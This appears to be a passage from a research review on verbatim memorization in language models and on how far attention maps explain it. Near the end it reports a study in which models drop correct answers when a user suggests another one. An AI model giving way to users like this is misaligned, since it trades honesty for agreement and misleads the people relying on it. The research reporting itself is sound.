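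They tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. Some included up to 20 tokens of the suffix, while others were shortened or had a word replaced by a similar one. For two of the methods, the share of fully recoverable passages rose from 22 to 56 percent. The difference is exaggerated because one original prompt is compared with the best of many altered ones, but the result shows that the passages were still in the model.

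Lasy and colleagues looked for the model components responsible for starting and for continuing a memorized passage. They searched about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts from the Pile and kept the 4,047 for which GPT-Neo 125M reproduced 50 tokens exactly when given the preceding 50. They then shortened each prefix until the model generated different text. At that point, adding one more token of the true text could make the model resume the memorized passage.

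They built two sets of paired texts around these points. The table shows an example of each, with most of the biography omitted.

| Task | Text | Model's next token | Paired text | Model's next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | "... is a South Korean fencer" | "who" (memorized text has a period) | "... is a South Korean sprinter" | A period |
| Continuing | "... is a Polish weightlifter." | "He" (as memorized) | "... is a Polish weightlifter who" | "competed" |

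The researchers treated the model as a network in which an edge connects two components if the output of one feeds into the other. GPT-Neo 125M has about 32,500 edges. Patching an edge changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the calculation alone. Testing every edge separately would be slow, so they estimated each edge's importance from gradients. They then searched for the smallest set of edges, called a circuit, that achieved at least 85 percent of the effect of patching everything.

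A circuit of 141 edges, 0.43 percent of the total, was enough to start a memorized continuation. The same circuit also controlled whether the continuation kept going. Patching values from the paired texts through these edges cut the model's accuracy on the next memorized token from 97.35 to 12.93 percent, about as low as patching every edge (13.26 percent). Patching values from the memorized texts into texts that had diverged from the memorized continuation restored the memorized token in 69 percent of cases.

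A circuit of only 14 edges was enough to continue a memorized passage. On the starting task, though, it achieved only 41 percent of the full effect, and it lowered the memorized token's score instead of raising it. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the components that start a recitation can also sustain it, but those that only sustain it cannot start one. Size explains part of the difference, since a larger circuit for continuing, with 141 edges, achieved 73 percent on the starting task.

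The paired texts make it doubtful that either circuit is specific to memorization. In the starting task, the preference for a period came from a biography that the model had not memorized, so the 141 edges may influence whether any biographical sentence ends or continues with "who". In the continuing task, the texts differ in their last token, and any competent model would follow "weightlifter." and "weightlifter who" with different words. The 14 edges may do little more than pass on which token came last. Repeating both tests on invented biographies would show whether the circuits do anything special for memorized ones.

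The circuits also failed when Lasy and colleagues used zeros or dataset averages in place of values from the paired texts. In the continuing task, the model then chose the token they were measuring at most 0.15 percent of the time. They expected poor results because such values can be unlike anything the model normally processes. Still, the failure means the evidence for these circuits depends on the particular pairs.

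Disrupting recitation also worked on other kinds of text. On web pages, patching the 141 edges reduced accuracy on the memorized token from 90.5 to 5.2 percent. Inducing recitation was harder. The same circuit raised accuracy only from 5.2 to 47.4 percent. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger controls when the model uses memorized content, while the content is spread through the model. The sonnet result fits this idea, because a longer prompt recovered text that the model no longer produced from the original prompt. But a longer prompt also narrows the possible continuations, which would help the model recover the text even without a separate trigger.

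### Memorizing with frozen attention

Training only some of a model's weights on new passages gives better evidence about where memorized content is stored. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters still memorized about 40 tokens when its attention heads were frozen. Only its feed-forward layers, which contain 35 percent of its weights, could change.

When each passage appeared once every 50,000 examples instead of every 10,000, this model couldn't memorize the passages, and neither could a model in which only the attention heads were trainable. Huang and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers are strictly necessary for verbatim memorization. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the attention heads contain only 17 percent of the weights, so they have less room to store anything.

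An attention head's maps can change even when its weights are frozen, because the head computes them from the vectors it receives, and those vectors change when training alters the feed-forward layers below. In this experiment, only the first layer's maps for a given text had to stay the same. Heads in later layers could have come to attend to different tokens, so the result doesn't show that attention stays the same when a model memorizes a passage.

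Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, show how much attention can change in this way. They trained small transformers from scratch with different parts frozen at their random starting values. In one task, the models had to memorize 262,144 random key-value pairs. In another, they had to find a value in the current text when given its key.

| Model | Random pairs memorized | Bits stored per trainable weight | Values found in the text |
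|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trainable | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Query and key matrices frozen | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| Attention weights fixed at random, whatever the text | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |
| Feed-forward layers frozen | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |

Query and key matrices determine attention, but the model in which they were frozen still learned to find values in the text. It used heads that looked up an earlier occurrence of a token and retrieved what followed it. This ability largely disappeared when the attention weights themselves were fixed.

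Memorizing the pairs depended much more on the feed-forward layers. Freezing them roughly halved the number of trainable weights, but storage per weight also fell by more than half, so having fewer trainable weights doesn't fully explain the result. The fully trainable model stored more per weight than any of the others, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that attention and feed-forward layers work together. However, each example in this task contained only a key and its value, so attention had much less to select from than it does with a long prefix.

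### Cues from attention, content from feed-forward layers

These experiments fit the possibility raised earlier for the notice from *The Nation*, that attention gathers the cues and feed-forward layers supply much of the wording. Once the model has produced "Thank", that word serves as a cue for the next token. Some tokens, such as the "you" after "Thank", need hardly any recall. The short-range attention that Dentan and colleagues observed in the last layers for Recall sequences could help predict them.

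Recent work on larger models supports the role of feed-forward layers. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited three of these layers (23 to 25) in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. They reasoned that changing the weights in some directions would raise the error on many kinds of text, while changing them in other directions would affect only a few texts. They removed the directions that would affect only a few texts, without using information about which passages the model had memorized.

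The edit reduced exact recitation of training passages from 99.9 to 3.4 percent, and of a separate set of historical quotations from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. It also raised perplexity on general text by 20 percent, so part of the drop in recitation probably reflects general damage. On factual questions, the model kept 74 to 86 percent of its original performance when it had to answer from memory, and 93 to 99 percent when the prompt included a source text. This difference would be expected if the edited layers supplied stored content and attention could still retrieve information from the prompt.

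The result of the edit seems to conflict with Haviv and colleagues' finding that late feed-forward layers rarely determine the word. The difference could arise because exact matching is so strict. If only 5 to 7 percent of tokens changed, independently of one another, about 3.4 percent of the suffixes would stay intact. A change that small would hardly be noticeable in a test of single words. Late layers can therefore be necessary for exact recitation even if earlier layers have usually selected the right candidate.

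*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that in the feed-forward layers, memorized sequences aligned with their own copies about twice as strongly as other text did, yet most of the parameters whose removal stopped recall were in attention. Both results make sense if the feed-forward layers store many passages separately but the same attention heads gather cues for them. Eichin and colleagues suggest that such a shared mechanism forms in a first-layer head during the first 10,000 steps of training, though that head may also serve ordinary text.

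The division of work is probably not strict, since attention heads can also store associations, as Dana and colleagues proved. It may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disabled attention and feed-forward outputs in several families and measured the effect on factual recall. The more important component varied, and the size of the feed-forward layers, the number or type of attention heads, and the tokenizer each failed to consistently explain why. Although facts are shorter than memorized passages and can be worded in many ways, the result is a reason not to assume that an account based mainly on Pythia and the GPT models applies to every transformer.

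## What an attention map can and cannot show

If attention gathers the cues for recall, an attention map shows which positions the cues came from but not what they were. The map leaves out the value vectors, which hold the information a head passes on, so the same attention weights can lead to different predictions.

Suppose a head at the end of the newsletter prefix gives three positions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model must choose between "Thank" and "Sign". In this invented example, each value vector has only two numbers, the amounts it adds to the logits of "Thank" and "Sign", and nothing else affects the choice.

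| Values at the three positions | Total for "Thank" | Total for "Sign" | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 2) | 1.4 | 0.6 | "Thank" |
| (2, 0), (0, 8), (0, 2) | 1.4 | 1.8 | "Sign" |
| (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, 2) | 1.0 | 2.0 | "Sign" |

The attention weights are the same in every row. In the last row, all three values are (1, 2), so the output is (1, 2) for any weights that add up to 1, whether the head is fully saturated or spreads its attention evenly.

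*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) uses this property to simplify training. Partway through training, its method gives selected heads a fixed pattern of attention weights that doesn't depend on the text. The outputs of these heads still vary from text to text because the value vectors depend on the text.

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested the role of values in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They paired prompts of equal length that had different answers, then ran the models on one prompt with keys or values from the other. When they swapped only the values, the models gave the other prompt's answer in 50 to 90 percent of cases. When they swapped only the keys, which changes the attention weights, the models didn't switch to the other answer, but they gave the correct one only 30 to 40 percent of the time. Factual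 recall therefore depended on both keys and values, though their effects are hard to separate completely because changing the values in one layer also changes the attention weights in the next.

An attention map is also harder to read in deeper layers, where a position no longer stands for one word. In the first layer, the value at "three" in the newsletter prefix depends on little more than that token. Several layers later, the vector at "three" may also contain the newsletter's name, which comes just before it. A large weight on "three" could then mean that the head is using the name, but not that it is using "inbox", which comes later. This problem affects the rare-word head in layer 1 of GPT-Neo much less than the short-range pattern that Dentan and colleagues found in the last six layers of Pythia 12B.

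### The debate about attention as explanation

Researchers first argued about these limits using networks older than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied bidirectional LSTMs, which process a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. Most of the models classified texts, such as film reviews or hospital records.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, words with large weights should also be important by other measures. But for an LSTM on film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only about 0.37. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. They suspect the LSTM lowers the correlation by mixing information from the whole text into every position.

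"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether different attention weights produce different predictions. In one negative review, the model gave a large weight to "waste", but another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead gave the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. When a hospital record showed that a patient had diabetes, however, a few words were decisive, and changing the weights often changed the prediction.

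Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied using the same kind of LSTM. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, so the weights did not come from any trained model. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. An average film review has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to a single number, so many different sets of weights will give almost the same result.

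They then tested whether the models needed attention. On one set of news articles, a model forced to use equal attention weights had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for ordinary attention. A task where attention makes so little difference can't show whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models to imitate the original predictions while using very different attention weights. This often worked, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's argument. But the new weights were usually less informative. A simple classifier that processed each word in isolation scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new weights.

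The attention weights of a head in a language model are more constrained than those in these classifiers, because the head outputs a whole vector. In GPT-2-XL, each value vector has 64 numbers. If a head attends to more than 65 positions, some other set of weights gives the same output, but with 65 or fewer, usually no other set does. Even then, different weights may change only a part of the output that later layers don't use.

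### Weighting attention by the values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that includes the values. For position *j*, it is the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O\|$$

The output matrix $W_O$ is included because it can stretch or shrink a value before it reaches the residual stream.

They applied the measure to a German-to-English translation model and to BERT, a 2018 transformer that processes a whole text at once and fills in missing words. BERT gives large attention weights to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. But the separator's transformed value vectors were short, especially where its weights were large (correlation -0.69), so it contributed little. This supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has no useful information to add.

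The measure also changed the result for rare words. In BERT, attention weights were almost unrelated to a word's rarity (correlation 0.06), but rarer words had longer transformed values (0.75). A study of weights alone would have missed the model's emphasis on rare words. The rare-word head in GPT-Neo stood out because of its attention weights, so its effect on the output could be larger or smaller than those weights suggest.

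Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If a value adds 10 to the logits of both "Thank" and "Sign", it is long but doesn't affect the choice between them. To explain a prediction, researchers need to calculate how much more each position adds to the correct token's logit than to the logits of competing tokens.

### Recent evidence from decoder language models

Decoder language models such as GPT and Pythia, which generate text from left to right, differ from both LSTMs and BERT, so the older results may not apply to them. Recent papers still disagree about how to interpret attention in these models. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) questions whether attention maps are evidence of how a model relates tokens to one another. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), Lan, Xu and colleagues developed a measure based on which input tokens consistently receive the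 most attention. They report that it identifies important tokens about as faithfully as more complex methods.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention directly by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four models. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, and gains and losses roughly canceled out in OPT-1.3B. Predictions got worse in the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, though they ran it only twice. They conclude that these tokens matter because of the information their vectors hold, not how much attention they receive.

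This conclusion is too broad for the experiment. Changing every head in the same way doesn't test whether one head needs its particular weights. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase in attention only between tokens five positions apart, but much of the failure to improve occurred at longer distances.

They also report that a model's average decline in attention with distance does not predict how well it retrieves facts, but their figures suggest otherwise. Between five and 80 tokens, attention fell by 90 percent in the smaller LLaMA and by 82 percent in OPT. OPT also ranked the correct name first more often, in 84 percent of trials compared with 58.5 percent for LLaMA, as one would expect if attention helped. A comparison of two models can't rule out other causes, but it doesn't support their claim.

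*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides the best evidence that attention weights can control a decoder's behavior. It studies why models abandon a correct answer when a user writes something like "I think the answer is B". In two model families, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the final stage of reinforcement learning had made this hint more influential. In six middle layers, the researchers replaced the attention weights of the model from before that stage with those of the model from after it, and vice versa. Each model still computed everything else with its own learned weights.

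The swap moved the hint's influence 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other model's level. In an earlier Tulu control, swapping some random sets of layers had moved it 63 to 74 percent of the way, which broke a rule Gupta and colleagues had set in advance. Those sets included layer 17, which contains a head that strongly affects the answer. They excluded that layer from the final controls, where swapping six randomly chosen layers moved the influence less than 30 percent of the way.

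Following a hint differs from reciting a memorized passage because the hint is in the prompt and most of the passage isn't. The study still shows that a change in attention weights can account for much of a change in behavior, and that researchers can test this directly.

### From signature to mechanism

To argue that a difference in attention reveals the mechanism of recall, researchers have to establish five premises. Each needs its own evidence and faces its own objection:

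| Premise | Evidence needed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention differs on memorized text | Measurements for each head, with the variation between texts | An attention sink or a few unusual heads could produce the average difference |
| 2. Text type and predictability do not explain it | The same text in models trained with and without it, or a matched control | The model may have trained on near-copies of the "new" text |
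| 3. It is not a by-product of the model's confidence | Comparison of tokens predicted with equal confidence | Recall makes a model confident, so matching for confidence may hide a real effect |
| 4. The differing weights carry information that the output uses | Value-weighted attention, and interventions that change only the weights | The values may be short or nearly equal |
| 5. Changing those weights alters recall more than other prediction | The same intervention on memorized text and equally confident new text | Exact recall breaks easily under any disturbance |

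In the second premise, predictability means how well a model could predict the text without having trained on it. In the third, confidence means how certain the model is of the text after training on it. A phone number has low predictability, but a model that has memorized it can be very confident.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro provide the most direct evidence for the first premise, but they measured attention weights without values and did not test the second or third premise. Researchers could test the second with material from two projects. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) divides book excerpts into 12 groups that a model trains on between 1 and 128 times. It balances the groups so that a model trained only on web pages predicts each about equally well. *Hubble* (2025) inserts test material into the training data between 0 and 256 times. Either could be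 used to measure how attention changes as the number of copies increases.

The third premise needs some care. A model calculates its probabilities after all its heads have finished, so confidence can't directly cause attention, but both could have the same cause. If the early layers have already determined the next token, later heads may put their weight on an attention sink, which also produces saturated rows. Value-weighted attention could help test this. If the extra saturated rows put their weight on tokens with short transformed values, as BERT does with its separator, the heads are probably idle. If those values are long, the heads could be retrieving something.

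Comparing different models provides little evidence about this premise. In Adeseye and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-1.5B was more confident than LLaMA-1B even though its attention was slightly more diffuse, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Dinh and colleagues come closest to testing the fourth and fifth premises on recited text. They selected book passages from which a model could reproduce the next 40 tokens, then set the keys of up to 20 keywords per book to zero in a few heads. In most models, this reduced recall more than zeroing the keys of randomly chosen words. When they zeroed keys in every head of OLMo 2 13B, recall fell sharply if the keys belonged to keywords but hardly at all if they belonged to random words. This fits the idea that distinctive words serve as cues.

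However, they incorrectly describe a zero key as preventing any attention to the keyword. A zero key makes the attention score 0, and softmax still gives that position some weight. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, setting the first key to zero lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.21. If its score had been negative, its weight would have risen. The experiment also used only memorized passages. Keywords might matter just as much when a model continues a new story about the same characters, so the fifth premise remains untested.

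A head might be essential for recall even though its attention weights look the same on memorized and new text, because only the value vectors differ. The lack of a visible signature of memorization in attention maps therefore wouldn't show that attention plays no part in recall.

### An experiment that would test the premises together

Huang and colleagues' paired models and Gupta and colleagues' swap each provide part of a suitable experiment. Researchers could combine them as follows:

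1. Take one snapshot of a model and continue training two copies on the same data, but insert a different set of new passages for each copy. The two sets should match in text type, repetition and initial predictability. Every passage then has one model that trained on it and one that did not.
2. Give both models each passage one true token at a time, and record their attention weights, value vectors and confidence.
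3. Run each model again with the other model's attention weights while keeping its own value vectors fixed at their recorded levels.
4. Measure how the probability of each correct token changes.
5. Repeat the swap on text that neither model trained on, using tokens that the models predict with equal confidence.

Comparing the recorded weights on the same passage tests the first two premises. Restricting that comparison to equally confident tokens tests the third, the swap tests the fourth, and the new text provides the comparison for the fifth. Measuring probabilities avoids relying on exact matches, which fail if a single token is wrong.

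Researchers can express the result as the share of the difference between the models that the swap accounts for:

$$M = \frac{s - a}{b - a}$$

Here $a$ is the first model's average log-probability for the correct tokens, $b$ is the other model's, and $s$ is the first model's after the swap. Suppose the first model, which trained on the passage, averages -0.1, the other averages -3.1, and the swap lowers the first model to -1.0. Then *M* is 0.3, so attention weights account for 30 percent of the difference. On new text, $a$ and $b$ would be almost equal and *M* would be unstable, so researchers should compare the changes in log-probability directly.

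Keeping the value vectors fixed makes this test stricter than Gupta and colleagues' swap, in which later layers could compute new values from the altered vectors. It may also understate the role of attention, because the recorded values already contain information that the original attention gathered. Running both versions would show how much of the effect depends on the recomputed values.

| Result | What it would suggest |
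|---|---|
| Attention hardly differs between the models on the same passage | Differences in earlier studies came mainly from the kind of text |
| Attention differs, but the swap has little effect | The difference is mostly a by-product |
| The swap harms recall and equally confident new text alike | The weights serve prediction in general |
| The swap harms recall more, but doesn't help the model that never trained on the passage | Attention gathers cues for recall, and other components supply the words |
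| The swap also gives the untrained model much of the recall | Changes in attention account for much of what the other model learned |

The fourth result seems most likely because a model could still memorize a lot with frozen attention heads. The last result would be surprising for text with unpredictable details, since attention weights alone can't supply a name that the model never learned.

The two copies would also differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the passages, because small differences in training accumulate. A third copy, trained on the same passages as the first but in a different order, would show how large this effect is. If swapping attention between the first and third copies harmed recall just as much for a passage both had memorized, the harm would come from mixing two models rather than from removing what one had learned.
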